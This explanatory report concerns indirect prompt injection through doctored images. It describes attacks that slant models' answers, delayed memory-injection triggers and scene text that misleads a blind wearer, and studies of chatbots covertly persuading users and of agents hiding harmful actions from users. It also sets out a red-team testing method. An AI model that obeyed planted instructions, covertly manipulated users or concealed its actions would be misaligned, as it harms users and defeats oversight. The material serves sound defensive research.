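In this indirect attack, the outsider who doctors the picture doesn't know what the user will ask, can't add any text to the conversation and may not know which model the user has. A fixed reply would therefore rarely fit the question. Zhang and colleagues instead count an attack as successful only if the answer meets two conditions:

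α(y, z) = 1 and β(p, x, y) = 1

Here y is the model's answer, z is the slant the attacker wants, p is the user's question and x is the picture. The function α equals 1 if the answer has the slant, and β equals 1 if the answer appropriately answers the question about the picture. The doctored picture must also look similar to the original.

### How often the slant appeared

Zhang and colleagues tested MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, three open models from 2023 that are far weaker than today's. None could reliably read even black words on a white background. The researchers used 15 pictures, with 100 questions about each, and kept 60% of the questions for testing. They tried twelve goals, including changing the language or formality of the answers, and used other AI models or simple text searches to check most of the results. For comparison, they also typed the attacker's instruction directly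 into the prompt, which a real attacker could not do.

The table shows the results for six of the goals. Each cell gives the percentage of answers with the slant for a clean picture, a clean picture with a typed instruction, and a doctored picture, in that order.

| Slant | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive tone | 18 / 61 / 44 | 13 / 68 / 41 | 11 / 36 / 43 |
| Negative tone | 16 / 16 / 33 | 3 / 25 / 5 | 26 / 2 / 18 |
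| Republican reading | 0 / 22 / 45 | 0 / 27 / 18 | 0 / 13 / 27 |
| Democratic reading | 0 / 15 / 38 | 0 / 37 / 15 | 0 / 10 / 37 |
| Promotion of Bitconnect | 0 / 36 / 51 | 0 / 9 / 33 | 0 / 1 / 49 |
| Attacker's link | 0 / 11 / 22 | 0 / 9 / 25 | 0 / 1 / 31 |

The doctored pictures had uneven results across the twelve goals, though Zhang and colleagues call them comparable to typed instructions for all twelve. Promotion worked better through pictures than through typed instructions on all three models. Pictures meant to produce a negative tone hardly worked on LLaVA, and on InstructBLIP they produced fewer negative answers than clean pictures did. Where pictures did better, it was partly because these models were bad at following typed instructions. Current models are much better at it, so the comparison doesn't show that pictures would have the same advantage today.

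Some of the slants were also obvious enough that most users would notice something was wrong. When a user asked what the colour of a red apple represented, a picture with a Democratic slant made LLaVA answer that it stood for the redistribution of wealth.

#### Whether the answers still fit the picture

The researchers checked that the doctored pictures kept their meaning. They compared the pictures' pixels and the models' internal vectors before and after the change. They also asked each model whether a correct label still described the picture, and LLaVA answered yes 96% of the time, compared with 100% for clean pictures. Finally, they used ChatGPT to rate whether each answer was relevant to the question and the picture. It rated about 96% of the answers relevant, but none of the answers to pictures from an older jailbreak method.

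These checks measure relevance, which is a weaker standard than accuracy or balance. "This could be a chance to buy" is a relevant answer to a question about a falling share price, but it may still mislead an investor. Zhang and colleagues also report the two conditions for success, slant and relevance, separately, though this makes little difference here. If 44% of answers have the slant and 96% are relevant, at least 44 + 96 − 100 = 40% must meet both conditions.

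#### Other models and simple defences

Pictures prepared on one version of MiniGPT-4 also slanted the answers of four other open models. On average, 39% of those models' answers were positive when the attacker wanted a positive tone, compared with 16% for clean pictures. The attack failed on GPT-4o, the only commercial model tested. The share of positive answers fell from 28% to 23%, and the share of negative answers rose only from 5% to 6%. Neutral answers became more common, which might help someone play down bad news, but GPT-4o's answers were mostly neutral anyway. These figures are also favourable to the attacker, because the researchers reported the best of ten versions of each doctored picture.

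Saving a doctored picture as a compressed JPEG removed most of the effect on MiniGPT-4. Positive answers fell from 44% to 23%, close to the 18% for clean pictures. Adding random noise gave no protection. With noise, 66% of answers had the positive slant and 32% the negative one. Zhang and colleagues report these figures, yet write that noise gave results similar to compression.

An adapted attack kept a positive rate of 52% despite JPEG compression, but it put a visible patch on the picture that a user might notice. Another defence compares a model's vectors for a picture with its vectors for slightly changed copies. The two sets should be similar if nobody has tampered with the picture. This defence separated clean from doctored pictures fairly well on two models but not on LLaVA.

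#### Newer models and pictures of the real world

Schlarmann and Hein (2026), in *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations*, obtained a more targeted effect on newer open models, including Qwen3-VL. A chatbot usually keeps a picture in its input for the rest of the conversation. Given one of their doctored pictures, the model answered normally until the user asked, for example, which stock to buy, and then it recommended the attacker's choice. The attack could still work after more than 25 unrelated exchanges. The models sometimes invented reasons for the recommendation, and they also recommended a car that does not exist.

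The attack's success varied with the model and the topic, and Qwen3-VL generally resisted it better than its predecessor. But an attacker can test many pictures in advance and spread only those that work. The attack requires full access to the target model or to a public model on which the target is based, and Schlarmann and Hein leave open whether it could work on models available only through a provider's interface. They conclude that large-scale manipulation of users is feasible, but they did not test how the answers affect users. The study's only participants were four people who checked the scoring of the answers.

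Instructions can also reach a model through a camera. In *Devil in the Lens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed written instructions in scenes that a wearer of AI glasses might look at, and tested 12 models. Some instructions made a model describe a person or an event negatively. Others could make it tell a visually impaired wearer that the way ahead was flat when there were stairs. The success rate reached 96% in simulations and 60% in real scenes. These rates measure the models' answers, not what wearers would do, though someone who can't see the stairs would plausibly act on the answer.

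### Eight weeks of hidden argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment on whether covert slants in a chatbot's answers change people's minds. The researchers built a chatbot, had registered voters from three US states use it for four weeks, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For one group, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the topic fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups kept an unmodified chatbot. After eight weeks, one of these two groups also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

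The hidden arguments shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), so the true effect may have been zero. The single open conversation shifted it by 21 points. On a finer scale that combined three questions, the hidden arguments had a statistically significant effect of 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the open conversation's 0.36.

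The chatbot had few opportunities to argue. It brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users in this group never encountered the topic at all. This was despite the researchers' efforts to create openings, such as adding an economics story to every user's news digest. The instruction raised the share of users who received at least one argument against their view by 51 percentage points. If it affected opinions only through those arguments, the average effect on the users it reached was

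0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

If the topic's rarity explained the whole gap, this number would be close to 0.36. Missed opportunities therefore account for roughly a factor of two in the tenfold gap, and weak arguments for a factor of five. The sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

Users with the modified chatbot were also slightly more likely to say that it was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. A company that argued more often or more forcefully would probably have more effect, but would also be easier to catch.

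The small shift in opinion that Velez and colleagues found weakens the fear that slanted pictures could quietly change political opinions. They controlled the chatbot for eight weeks and chose an issue on which they expected opinions to move easily. Someone who posts a doctored picture controls neither the chatbot nor the conversation, and needs a user to show the picture to a vulnerable model and ask a relevant question. The picture's effect on political views would probably be even smaller, although nobody has measured it. Velez and colleagues note that a small shift could still matter in a close election.

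### Decisions made on the spot

The result may not apply to purchases or investments. A user who uploads a stock chart has already raised the topic, so the attacker doesn't have to wait for it to come up. The user may have no settled view of the company, and the slant only has to influence them until they click "buy". Where software ranks applicants by a model's score, the slant may change the ranking without having to persuade anyone.

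The chatbot experiment provides weak evidence of this. The effect was 0.099 standard deviations among users who had an opening for the topic within a day of the final survey, and 0.059 among those who had one within a week. The users' own behaviour determined which group they were in, so the difference might have other causes. Even the larger effect was less than a third of the effect of the open conversation.

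#### Choosing a book

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) provides better evidence. The researchers had 2,012 frequent e-book readers choose a book they would actually receive. They secretly labelled a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so about 20% of readers would have chosen a sponsored book by chance.

Of the readers who used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4% chose one. Of those who used a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did. The share rose to 61.2% when the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade readers, and was 40.7% when they also told it to hide its intention. Hiding made the persuasion less effective, as it does with faint words in a picture, but the share was still about 14 percentage points higher than with neutral descriptions.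 Only 14.6% of the readers whose chatbot hid its intention reported noticing any bias.

Disclosure did not protect readers much either. When the researchers warned them that the chatbot would promote some books and labelled those books "Sponsored", 55.5% still chose one. A general warning that pictures may contain hidden instructions might therefore do little for users, because the affected answers would not be labelled.

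The persuasion clearly changed which book people took, but it is less clear that it left them worse off. A free book is a small matter, and many readers may have been nearly indifferent between two titles. When offered $1 instead of the book, readers in the persuasion groups kept it about as often as the others did. After they learned about the sponsored books, about 5 percentage points fewer kept it.

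#### Money and health

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested choices with higher apparent stakes in experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants either talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had the covert goal of promoting one option, or read information cards that favoured the same option.

In the finance experiments, participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and could then stake a small bonus on their strategy. Those who talked to the model were more likely than those who read the cards to switch to the option it favoured, and more likely to stake money, even when the model was told not to deceive participants or invent misinformation. Telling it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear, made no significant difference to either result. A one-sided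 answer may therefore be enough for someone who doctors a chart, even if it contains no false statement that the user could check.

The effect depended on the subject. In the health experiments, which concerned food supplements, the model changed some stated preferences but did not significantly change how many people gave up money for a trial. Results in India also differed from the other two countries. The cards were slanted too, so the comparison measures only what a conversation adds to slanted information, and the full effect of the slant may be larger.

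*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports larger effects in a smaller study of 233 people. Participants rated one good option and three harmful ones before and after talking to an assistant. In financial scenarios, they switched to a harmful option in about 61% of cases when the assistant had a hidden aim. With a neutral assistant, the rate was 28% in the paper's detailed results but 36% in its abstract. Of the participants whose assistant had a hidden aim, 87% still considered it helpful.

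The choices in this study were hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by trusting the assistant. Research ethics limit how much an experiment can let people lose, so such studies can't directly demonstrate the "significant harm" that Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act requires.

### The missing experiment

No study appears to have given people answers slanted by a doctored picture and measured what they then decide. Zhang and colleagues name the effect on human users as a topic for future research. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) notes that a successful prompt injection does not by itself show that users act on the result. It also tests whether users approve what a manipulated agent proposes, but only with simulated users.

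Researchers have therefore separately measured some of the steps between a picture and a person's decision, and have only inferred others.

| Step | Measured | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| A doctored picture slants the model's answer | On several open models | On most commercial models; positive and negative slants failed on GPT-4o |
| The answer still fits the question and the picture | On three old models, with ChatGPT as the judge | On newer models that give longer answers |
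| The user doesn't notice the slant | For chatbots with hidden sales instructions | For answers about doctored pictures |
| The user decides differently | For books, small bonuses and hypothetical choices | For answers about doctored pictures, and for large sums |
| The user suffers serious harm | Not measured | For every kind of slanted answer |

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the first step. On MiniGPT-4, doctored pictures raised the share of positive answers by 26 percentage points. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, covert persuasion changed the choices of about 14% of readers compared with neutral descriptions. If slanted answers about pictures had the same effect on people, doctored pictures would change

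0.26 × 0.14 ≈ 0.036

or between three and four decisions in every 100. On GPT-4o, where the pictures did not make answers more positive, the result would be zero.

The second factor is probably too high for most pictures. Salvi's chatbot could present several books, respond to objections and keep returning to the sponsored ones, and its readers had come for a recommendation. A doctored chart may slant only one or two paragraphs. But a picture can reach many people with little extra effort, and an attacker who wants to move a stock's price may need only a few of them to buy shares.

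Researchers could run the missing experiment without much difficulty. They could repeat the choice between two funds, give every participant the same chart and question, and randomly vary whether the model received the original chart or a doctored copy. Comparing the two groups' choices would show the overall effect of doctoring the chart, including cases in which the slant never appeared or the participant ignored it.

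Doctored pictures also weaken one of the safeguards that Velez and colleagues propose, which is for outsiders to regularly put the same questions to a chatbot and check its answers for political bias. These checks could reveal a slant that the company has built into the chatbot. But a slant that comes from a picture appears only in conversations that contain that picture, so an auditor who doesn't have it would find nothing wrong.

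## How to test whether images remain an open route

Readers of a slanted answer can rarely tell that an image caused it, but an organisation can test in advance whether images can steer its AI system. The basic method is to give the system the same tasks many times, with the same planted instruction sometimes in text and sometimes in an image, and count how often the system obeys it in each form. PaperGuard made a similar comparison for AI reviewers.

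Official guidance covers most parts of such a test. In January 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, published lessons from its own experiments in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. It developed its attacks with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that also maintains Inspect, a free framework for testing language models. CAISI's test code, *AgentDojo Inspect*, is public. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* recommends regular attack simulations in which testers treat the model as an untrusted user. CAISI planted its instructions in text, so testers who want to know about images have to add their own comparison of text and image attacks.

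### Which routes to test

Suppose that a company wants to test the AI assistant that its purchasing officers use to summarise suppliers' proposals. The testers first list every route by which outsiders' content reaches the model, along with the rule and the check that apply to each. For this invented company, the list might look like this:

| Route | Rule against planted instructions | Check before the model |
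|---|---|---|
| Text of a supplier's PDF | Supplier terms, "in any medium" | Text filter |
| Figures in the same PDF | Supplier terms, "in any medium" | None |
| Text of emails from strangers | None | Text filter |
| Pictures in emails from strangers | None | None |
| Screenshots of suppliers' websites | None | AI provider's safeguards |
| Notes saved from earlier tasks | Internal policy on written notes | Text filter |
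| Pictures saved with those notes | None, because the policy covers only text | None |

The last row contains a gap in wording, and the figures in PDFs are a gap in enforcement. A list cannot show gaps in compliance, so the company also needs a test.

Testers can easily forget to check an assistant's saved notes. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, an article by the security company Invicti, points out that an instruction saved to an assistant's memory affects every later session that reads it. Testers therefore have to plant the instruction in one session and look for its effect in another.

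Testers should build the list from records of what the model received, not from what users uploaded. The same slides can reach a model with their pictures if uploaded as a PDF but without them if uploaded as a PowerPoint file, so each file type needs its own entry. If the software uses OCR, the extracted text is another route. OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard*, a catalogue of testable requirements for AI systems, requires developers to treat text extracted from images as untrusted, according to *The First Real Standard for AI Security* (2026). Testers can check this by tracing a sentence from an image to see whether the software runs it through the same filter as a sentence from an email.

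### A harmless instruction to look for

The planted instruction should be harmless if it ends up outside the test, and a program should be able to check whether the model obeyed it. One suitable instruction is to have the assistant add a reference code to its summary. The code should be random and different for each document, like the phrases in ICML's trap for reviewers, so that it will almost never appear by chance.

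A model may be more likely to add a code than to do something harmful, so testers need a second marker that resembles the harm they fear. In a closed test environment, the instruction could tell the assistant to email a document to a dummy address or to rank one supplier first. The ranking is harder to grade because the supplier might deserve to come first, so testers would have to compare its rank with and without the instruction.

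CAISI tried five malicious tasks on an agent that used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. They ranged from sending a stranger a harmless email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but some tasks succeeded far more often than others. Running a malicious program had both a high success rate and serious consequences. Stealing files succeeded less often, but CAISI warns against dismissing it because a single success would do so much harm. A report should therefore give the result for each task as well as the average.

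### The same task with text, an image or neither

For each task, the testers prepare three versions of a document. One contains the instruction as text, another has the same words in an image at the same place on the page, and the third has no instruction. Everything else, including the user's request, stays the same. Every trial starts in a new conversation, and the trials run in random order so that a model update during the test does not affect only one version of the document.

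A pixel perturbation contains no words, so testers can't match its wording to a text version. They can instead design it to have the same effect as the written instruction, such as ranking one supplier higher, and compare whether each achieves that effect. Creating a perturbation takes more skill than typing words into a chart, and many organisations would need outside help.

A failed attack means little if the model never received the image or received it too small to read. Testers can check by asking the model, in a separate conversation, to transcribe the image as the assistant's software delivers it. In its tests of AI agents that browse the web, Anthropic counted only the planted instructions that the model viewed, because models take different paths through a website. The number it never viewed is also worth reporting, since a picture can't affect an agent until the agent opens it.

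The testers run all three versions with the safeguards on, as in the product people use, and again with them off to test the model alone. "Safeguards" here means everything around the model, such as text filters, OCR checks and classifiers. A company that buys its assistant from a provider may not be able to switch everything off, and it may not find published figures either. VentureBeat reported in early 2026 that Anthropic had published success rates with and without safeguards for Claude Opus 4.6, but OpenAI had not for GPT-5.2, nor had Google for Gemini 3.

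The documents without a planted instruction show how often the reference code appears by chance and how often the safeguards flag harmless material. Some of these documents should contain pictures with harmless instructions, such as an assembly diagram. If they contained only landscapes, a check that flags every picture containing a command would raise no false alarms in the test.

### An invented result

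Suppose the company tests 20 tasks ten times each in each medium, for a total of 200 attempts per medium. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Document | Model obeyed, safeguards on | Model obeyed, safeguards off |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction as text | 2 of 200 | 36 of 200 |
| Instruction in an image | 30 of 200 | 34 of 200 |
| No instruction | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |

With safeguards on, the success rate is 1% for text and 15% for images, a difference of 14 percentage points. If p_I and p_T are the two rates and n is the number of attempts for each medium, an approximate 95% interval for the difference is

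(p_I − p_T) ± 1.96 × √[ p_I(1 − p_I)/n + p_T(1 − p_T)/n ]

which here is 14 ± 5, or roughly 9 to 19 points. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the difference, and the rule has left the image route open.

The results without safeguards help to explain why, because the model alone follows planted instructions about as often in text (18%) as in images (17%). The safeguards stop almost all the text attacks but hardly any of the image attacks, so the company should start by fixing the safeguards. If the model alone had followed 3 text instructions and 32 image instructions, the more likely cause would be that its training against planted instructions carried over poorly to images. In that case, either a new filter or a different model might help.

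The interval assumes that all 200 attempts are independent, but ten attempts at the same task rarely are. Suppose the 30 successes came from only nine of the 20 tasks, in roughly equal numbers. If the testers treat each task as one observation, the interval widens to about 6 to 22 points. The conclusion still holds here, but it might not if the difference were smaller. For the same number of attempts, testing many different tasks usually gives a more reliable result than repeating a few tasks many times.

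A small difference between the text and image success rates doesn't prove that the model is safe. If the model obeyed the instructions 40% of the time in both media, the difference would be zero, but attacks through images would still often succeed. A small test can also miss a real difference. With 2 successes in 50 text attempts and 5 in 50 image attempts, the interval for the difference runs from about −4 to 16 points, so the true difference could be zero or large. Before the test, testers can write down the highest image success rate and the largest difference they would accept, so that they are less likely to interpret the results too favorably.

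### Attempts and scenarios

A success rate can count attempts or scenarios. The rate by attempt is the share of all attempts in which the model obeyed the hidden instruction. The rate by scenario is the share of scenarios, here the 20 tasks, in which the model obeyed at least once. For images, the invented test gives 15% by attempt and 45% (9 of 20) by scenario.

The gap between success per attempt and success per scenario can be much larger. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and AI companies, in which 464 people attacked 13 models. Against Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, only 0.5% of attempts succeeded, but attackers succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). Someone choosing a model could judge it nearly immune or quite vulnerable, depending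 on which rate they used.

A comparison of text and images also needs to define "attempt." Participants could try an attack and look at the answer before deciding whether to submit it for judging. They made about 272,000 tries and 68,000 submissions, of which 8,648 succeeded. The overall success rate is therefore 3.2% of tries, the measure that Dziemian and colleagues use, or 12.8% of submissions. Either measure is valid, but the comparison would be misleading if it used tries for one and submissions for the other.

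### An attacker who tries again

So far the testers have used instructions written in advance. In a second stage, an adaptive attacker sees the result of each attempt and changes the instruction's wording, size, colour or position before trying again. The text and image attackers need the same amount of time and number of attempts, because otherwise the comparison would partly measure differences in effort.

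CAISI tested how much this stage adds. The strongest existing attack succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 11% of cases, while the strongest new attack developed for this model succeeded in 81%. Testing only the existing attacks would have underestimated the risk about sevenfold. CAISI and the UK institute developed the new attack on one set of tasks and measured it on others, which matters because attackers who try many variants will find some that worked by luck. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings, including banking and travel.

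Repetition also helps an attacker who changes nothing, because a model can respond differently to the same input. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With the invented image rate of 15%, an attacker would have an 80% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. With the 1% rate for text, the chance would be about 10% after ten attempts and 63% after 100, so even text would be unsafe if an attacker could try that often.

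But the formula often overestimates success. In the invented test, only 45% of the tasks had an image success within ten attempts, rather than the predicted 80%, because the tasks were not equally vulnerable. If the attack always worked on three of the 20 tasks and never on the other 17, it would succeed on 15% of attempts, and on only 15% of tasks no matter how many times it was repeated. CAISI found a milder version of this when it repeated each attack 25 times. Average success rose from 57% to 80%, although 25 independent attempts with a 57% chance each would almost guarantee success.

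#### The computer-use test of early 2026

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows the same pattern in a test with more attempts. The model operated a computer through its graphical interface while an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan tried to make it follow planted instructions. The attacker had up to 200 attempts at each goal and could learn from its failures. The model used extended thinking, a setting in which it reasons at length before acting.

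| | Success at 1 attempt | At least one success in 200 attempts | Prediction for 200 independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% | nearly 100% |
| With safeguards | 9.7% | 57.1% | nearly 100% |

A simple mixture of impossible and achievable goals would explain the first row. Every 200-attempt success rate that Anthropic published for this test is a multiple of one fourteenth, which suggests that there were 14 goals and the attacker achieved 11 of them. If three goals were impossible and the other 11 succeeded 22.7% of the time per attempt, the average success rate would be 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200. The real mixture is surely more complicated, but some goals must have been much harder than others.

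So testers can't calculate the danger from a persistent attacker by putting an average first-attempt success rate into the formula. If the attempts at each goal are independent and the goals differ in difficulty, the formula overestimates the share of goals achieved. An attacker who learns from failures may do better than independent attempts would. To measure the success rate after 200 attempts reliably, testers have to make all 200.

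The safeguards also look less effective against repeated attempts, cutting the success rate by almost half at one attempt but by only about a quarter at 200. A buyer who saw only the first-attempt figures would overestimate the protection against an attacker who can keep trying.

The results after 200 attempts are imprecise because the test covered only 14 goals. Eleven successes out of 14 are consistent with a true rate of about 50% to 95%, and the safeguards' apparent benefit is a difference of three goals. Anthropic expects lower rates in real use because the attacker was strong and optimised against Claude, the model could always find the planted instructions, and the scenarios were simplified.

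The test is relevant to images because agents of this kind work from screenshots, but it does not isolate the effect of images. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a separate test in which it wrote software, even after 200 attempts. The two tests had different tasks and goals, and Anthropic had obtained a stronger version of the attacker for the computer-use test, although VentureBeat describes the "same attack" being moved from one system to another. Nobody can tell from these tests how much of the gap was due to the medium, which is why the company in the example uses the same tasks for both.

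### When no attack succeeds

If all attempts fail, the true success rate may still be above zero. With a true rate of p, the chance of n independent failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound, at 95% confidence, of about

3 / n

If 200 attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.5%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that a newer model, Claude Opus 5, resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, so the true rate for scenarios of that kind could still be as high as about 2.3%.

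Here n should be the number of goals, not the number of attempts, because the question is what share of goals a persistent attacker could achieve, and repeated attempts at the same goal are not independent. In the coding test for Claude models, the published rates after 200 attempts at each goal are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests 40 goals. The bound is then 3/40, or 7.5%. Using all 8,000 attempts as n would wrongly give a bound below 0.04%.

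The bound also applies only to attacks like those tested. If the testers wrote all their instructions in plain black letters, 1,000 failed attacks would not show whether faint letters or perturbations would work.

### Whether anybody noticed

The testers must then find out how often the people who are supposed to catch the attack would miss it. For the purchasing assistant, the named observers are the officers who upload the proposals. They should see the same documents as the model, mixed with clean ones, under their usual time pressure. The testers should not tell them in advance to look for hidden instructions, because they would then probably find more than they would at work. The testers could warn a separate group to measure how much detection would improve if the officers were more alert.

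The testers should record whether an officer notices the instruction in the picture and whether the officer notices its effect in the summary. The most important number is the share of all trials in which the model obeyed and the officer noticed nothing. The testers have to count these trials directly, as shown by another invented table, which divides the 200 image attempts with safeguards on by how visible the words were.

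| Words in the image | Attempts | Model obeyed | Observer noticed nothing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100 | 28 | 10 | 3 |
| Faint | 100 | 2 | 90 | 2 |
| Total | 200 | 30 | 100 | 5 |

The model obeyed in 15% of the trials and the observer noticed nothing in 50%. Multiplying the rates gives an estimate of 15 trials (7.5%) in which both happened, but the true number was only five. The estimate is too high because legible words are easier both for the model to follow and for the observer to spot. It would be too low if the attacker mixed a strong, invisible perturbation with clumsy visible words that rarely worked, because most successes would then come from images in which nobody noticed anything. From the two totals alone, the true number could be anything from 0 to 30.

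In symbols, with O for "the model obeyed" and U for "the observer noticed nothing":

P(O and U) = P(O) × P(U given O)

Multiplying is correct only if the second factor is calculated from the trials in which the model obeyed. In the example, that factor is 5/30, or about 17%, not 50%.

In most scenarios, Dziemian and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and did not reveal this in its final response. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16% of attempts, and its response passed the concealment test in about 53% of those cases. For Claude Opus 4.5, the concealment rate was 24%. A model that rarely obeys can thus also be more likely to reveal the attack when it does obey, although this pattern was not consistent across companies.

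These figures do not measure how often a person would be fooled. An AI judge stood in for the user, assessing the agent's visible response and actions without seeing the planted instruction. A purchasing officer who skims the summary might miss signs that the judge would catch, or might recognise that the supplier at the top of the list doesn't belong there.

#### False alarms

The false positive rate is the share of clean documents that a check wrongly flags. If the company's safeguards flag 4 of its 200 clean documents, the rate is 2%. At 500 proposals a week, that would mean about ten false alarms, enough that officers may start to ignore them. The testers should calculate this rate separately for people and software, and for text and images, since an extra image check can add false alarms.

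Some increase in successful attacks may be worth accepting to reduce false alarms. After Anthropic updated its safeguards for browser agents, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in three of 389 scenarios (0.77%), up from one (0.26%). That difference could easily be chance, while false positives in actual use fell to a fifteenth of their former level. Without the figure for false positives, the new version would have looked worse than the old one.

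### What a test can miss

Testing each route on the list separately can miss an attack that combines two of them. In the Ghostcommit demonstration, a text file of project conventions directed coding agents to a picture that contained the malicious instructions. A test of text files alone would have found nothing harmful, and an agent in a test of pictures alone might never have opened the image. Testers should therefore include a few scenarios in which harmless-looking text refers the model to an image. A test that ends with the first summary would also miss effects that appear late, as in the experiments where a doctored picture changed an answer only after many unrelated exchanges.

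Fixed sets of attacks become outdated. On the earlier version of Anthropic's computer-use test, the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking was 0% even after 200 attempts. When Gray Swan supplied a stronger attacker, the rate against the same model was 78.6%. The earlier test could no longer reveal the model's weaknesses, so the higher rate does not mean the model had become less safe.

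Test results also depend on which model the attacks were developed against. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that attacks developed against robust models tended to work on weaker ones, but not the other way around. According to Dziemian and colleagues, attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while none that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest, worked on Opus 4.5. Testing a strong model only with attacks from an old or weak one can therefore make it look safe. Attacks also fail unpredictably when repeated, even on the model they first beat, so a single failed run does not show that a developer has fixed the problem.

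Products change after the test. A new model, a higher default image resolution, support for another file type or a new tool can each open a route that used to be closed, and the provider may make such a change without any action by the customer. OWASP's *Input threats* advises organisations to log inputs and outputs, and adds that recording the model's version helps with later troubleshooting. For image injection, the log has to include the images as the model received them. The company could rerun a small set of paired tests after every known change, and every month in case of unannounced ones. A rise in the image success rate would be a clear warning, but a steady rate would be weaker evidence, because the attacks in the set stay the same and the provider may have trained its model on similar ones.

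According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP's 2026 guidance recommends designing the surrounding system on the assumption that attackers will eventually get past the model's defences, and limiting what the model can do and where its outputs can go. These limits are a way to prepare for attacks that no test has found, and the company can test them without an attack. In a closed environment, a tester with operator access tells the assistant to email a confidential document to an outside address, and checks whether the software blocks the message or asks an officer to approve it. The result holds for every way of delivering an instruction, but it covers only actions that software can block, which do not include slanting a summary.

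## How well current models and safeguards resist

The best commercial models resisted planted instructions much better in autumn 2026 than at the start of the year. But most published results combine text and image attacks, and they mainly count harmful actions, such as leaking a file, rather than slanted answers. These results are better evidence about whether an agent will forward someone's private email than about whether a doctored chart will slant an assistant's summary.

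### What each safeguard does

#### Training the model

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in the material it reads, for example by rewarding it for sticking to the user's request when a document contains a planted instruction. This narrows the gap in compliance. It can protect against planted instructions however they reach the model, if what the model learns from text carries over to images. But developers can't train a model to ignore all instructions in pictures, because it still has to follow the user's own, such as a handwritten list of chores.

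A model can become better at resisting malicious instructions from one source and worse at resisting them from another. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat its predecessor on every prompt injection test in the card, but warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. According to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026), the model is apparently weaker against instructions in text that staff paste into a conversation themselves. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, also lists the handling of pasted text as a difference from Opus 5.

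An uploaded picture arrives in the user's own message, just as pasted text does, so the weakness might extend to pictures. A company whose staff upload suppliers' files should test for it.

#### Inspecting what comes in

A separate check can inspect content before the model acts on it. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) describes "prompt injection probes" that examine tool results, such as a web page an agent has opened, and flag anything that looks like a planted instruction. Such a check closes the enforcement gap only for the kinds of content it can inspect well.

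Anthropic doesn't say how well its probes handle screenshots, but comparing two of its tests gives a hint. One tests coding agents, which work mostly with text, and the other tests computer-use agents, which work from screenshots. In both, Gray Swan's automated attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded without and with probes, for models that reasoned at length before acting.

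| Model | Coding | Graphical computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% → 2.09% | 7.14% → 5.11% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% → 2.42% | 2.50% → 1.93% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% → 0.09% | 2.25% → 1.46% |

The probes cut the attacker's success rate by 70% to 75% in coding but only by 23% to 35% in computer use. On two other models, the attacker succeeded so rarely in computer use that the probes had almost nothing to stop.

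The probes may be worse at recognising instructions in images, or the computer-use attacks may have been harder to catch, because Gray Swan optimised that attacker directly on the test cases but trained the coding attacker on earlier models. The pattern also reversed for Sonnet 5 when it did not reason first. The comparison is a good reason to test the probes with the same instruction as text and as an image, which would be needed to tell whether the medium makes the difference.

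Checks on incoming content can raise false alarms and interfere with one another. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) gives an example. A separate classifier screened requests to Fable 5.1, then Anthropic's most capable public model, for dangerous cybersecurity work. When the classifier flagged a request, the older Opus 4.8 answered instead. In the coding test, this happened with 95% of the requests that got a valid response.

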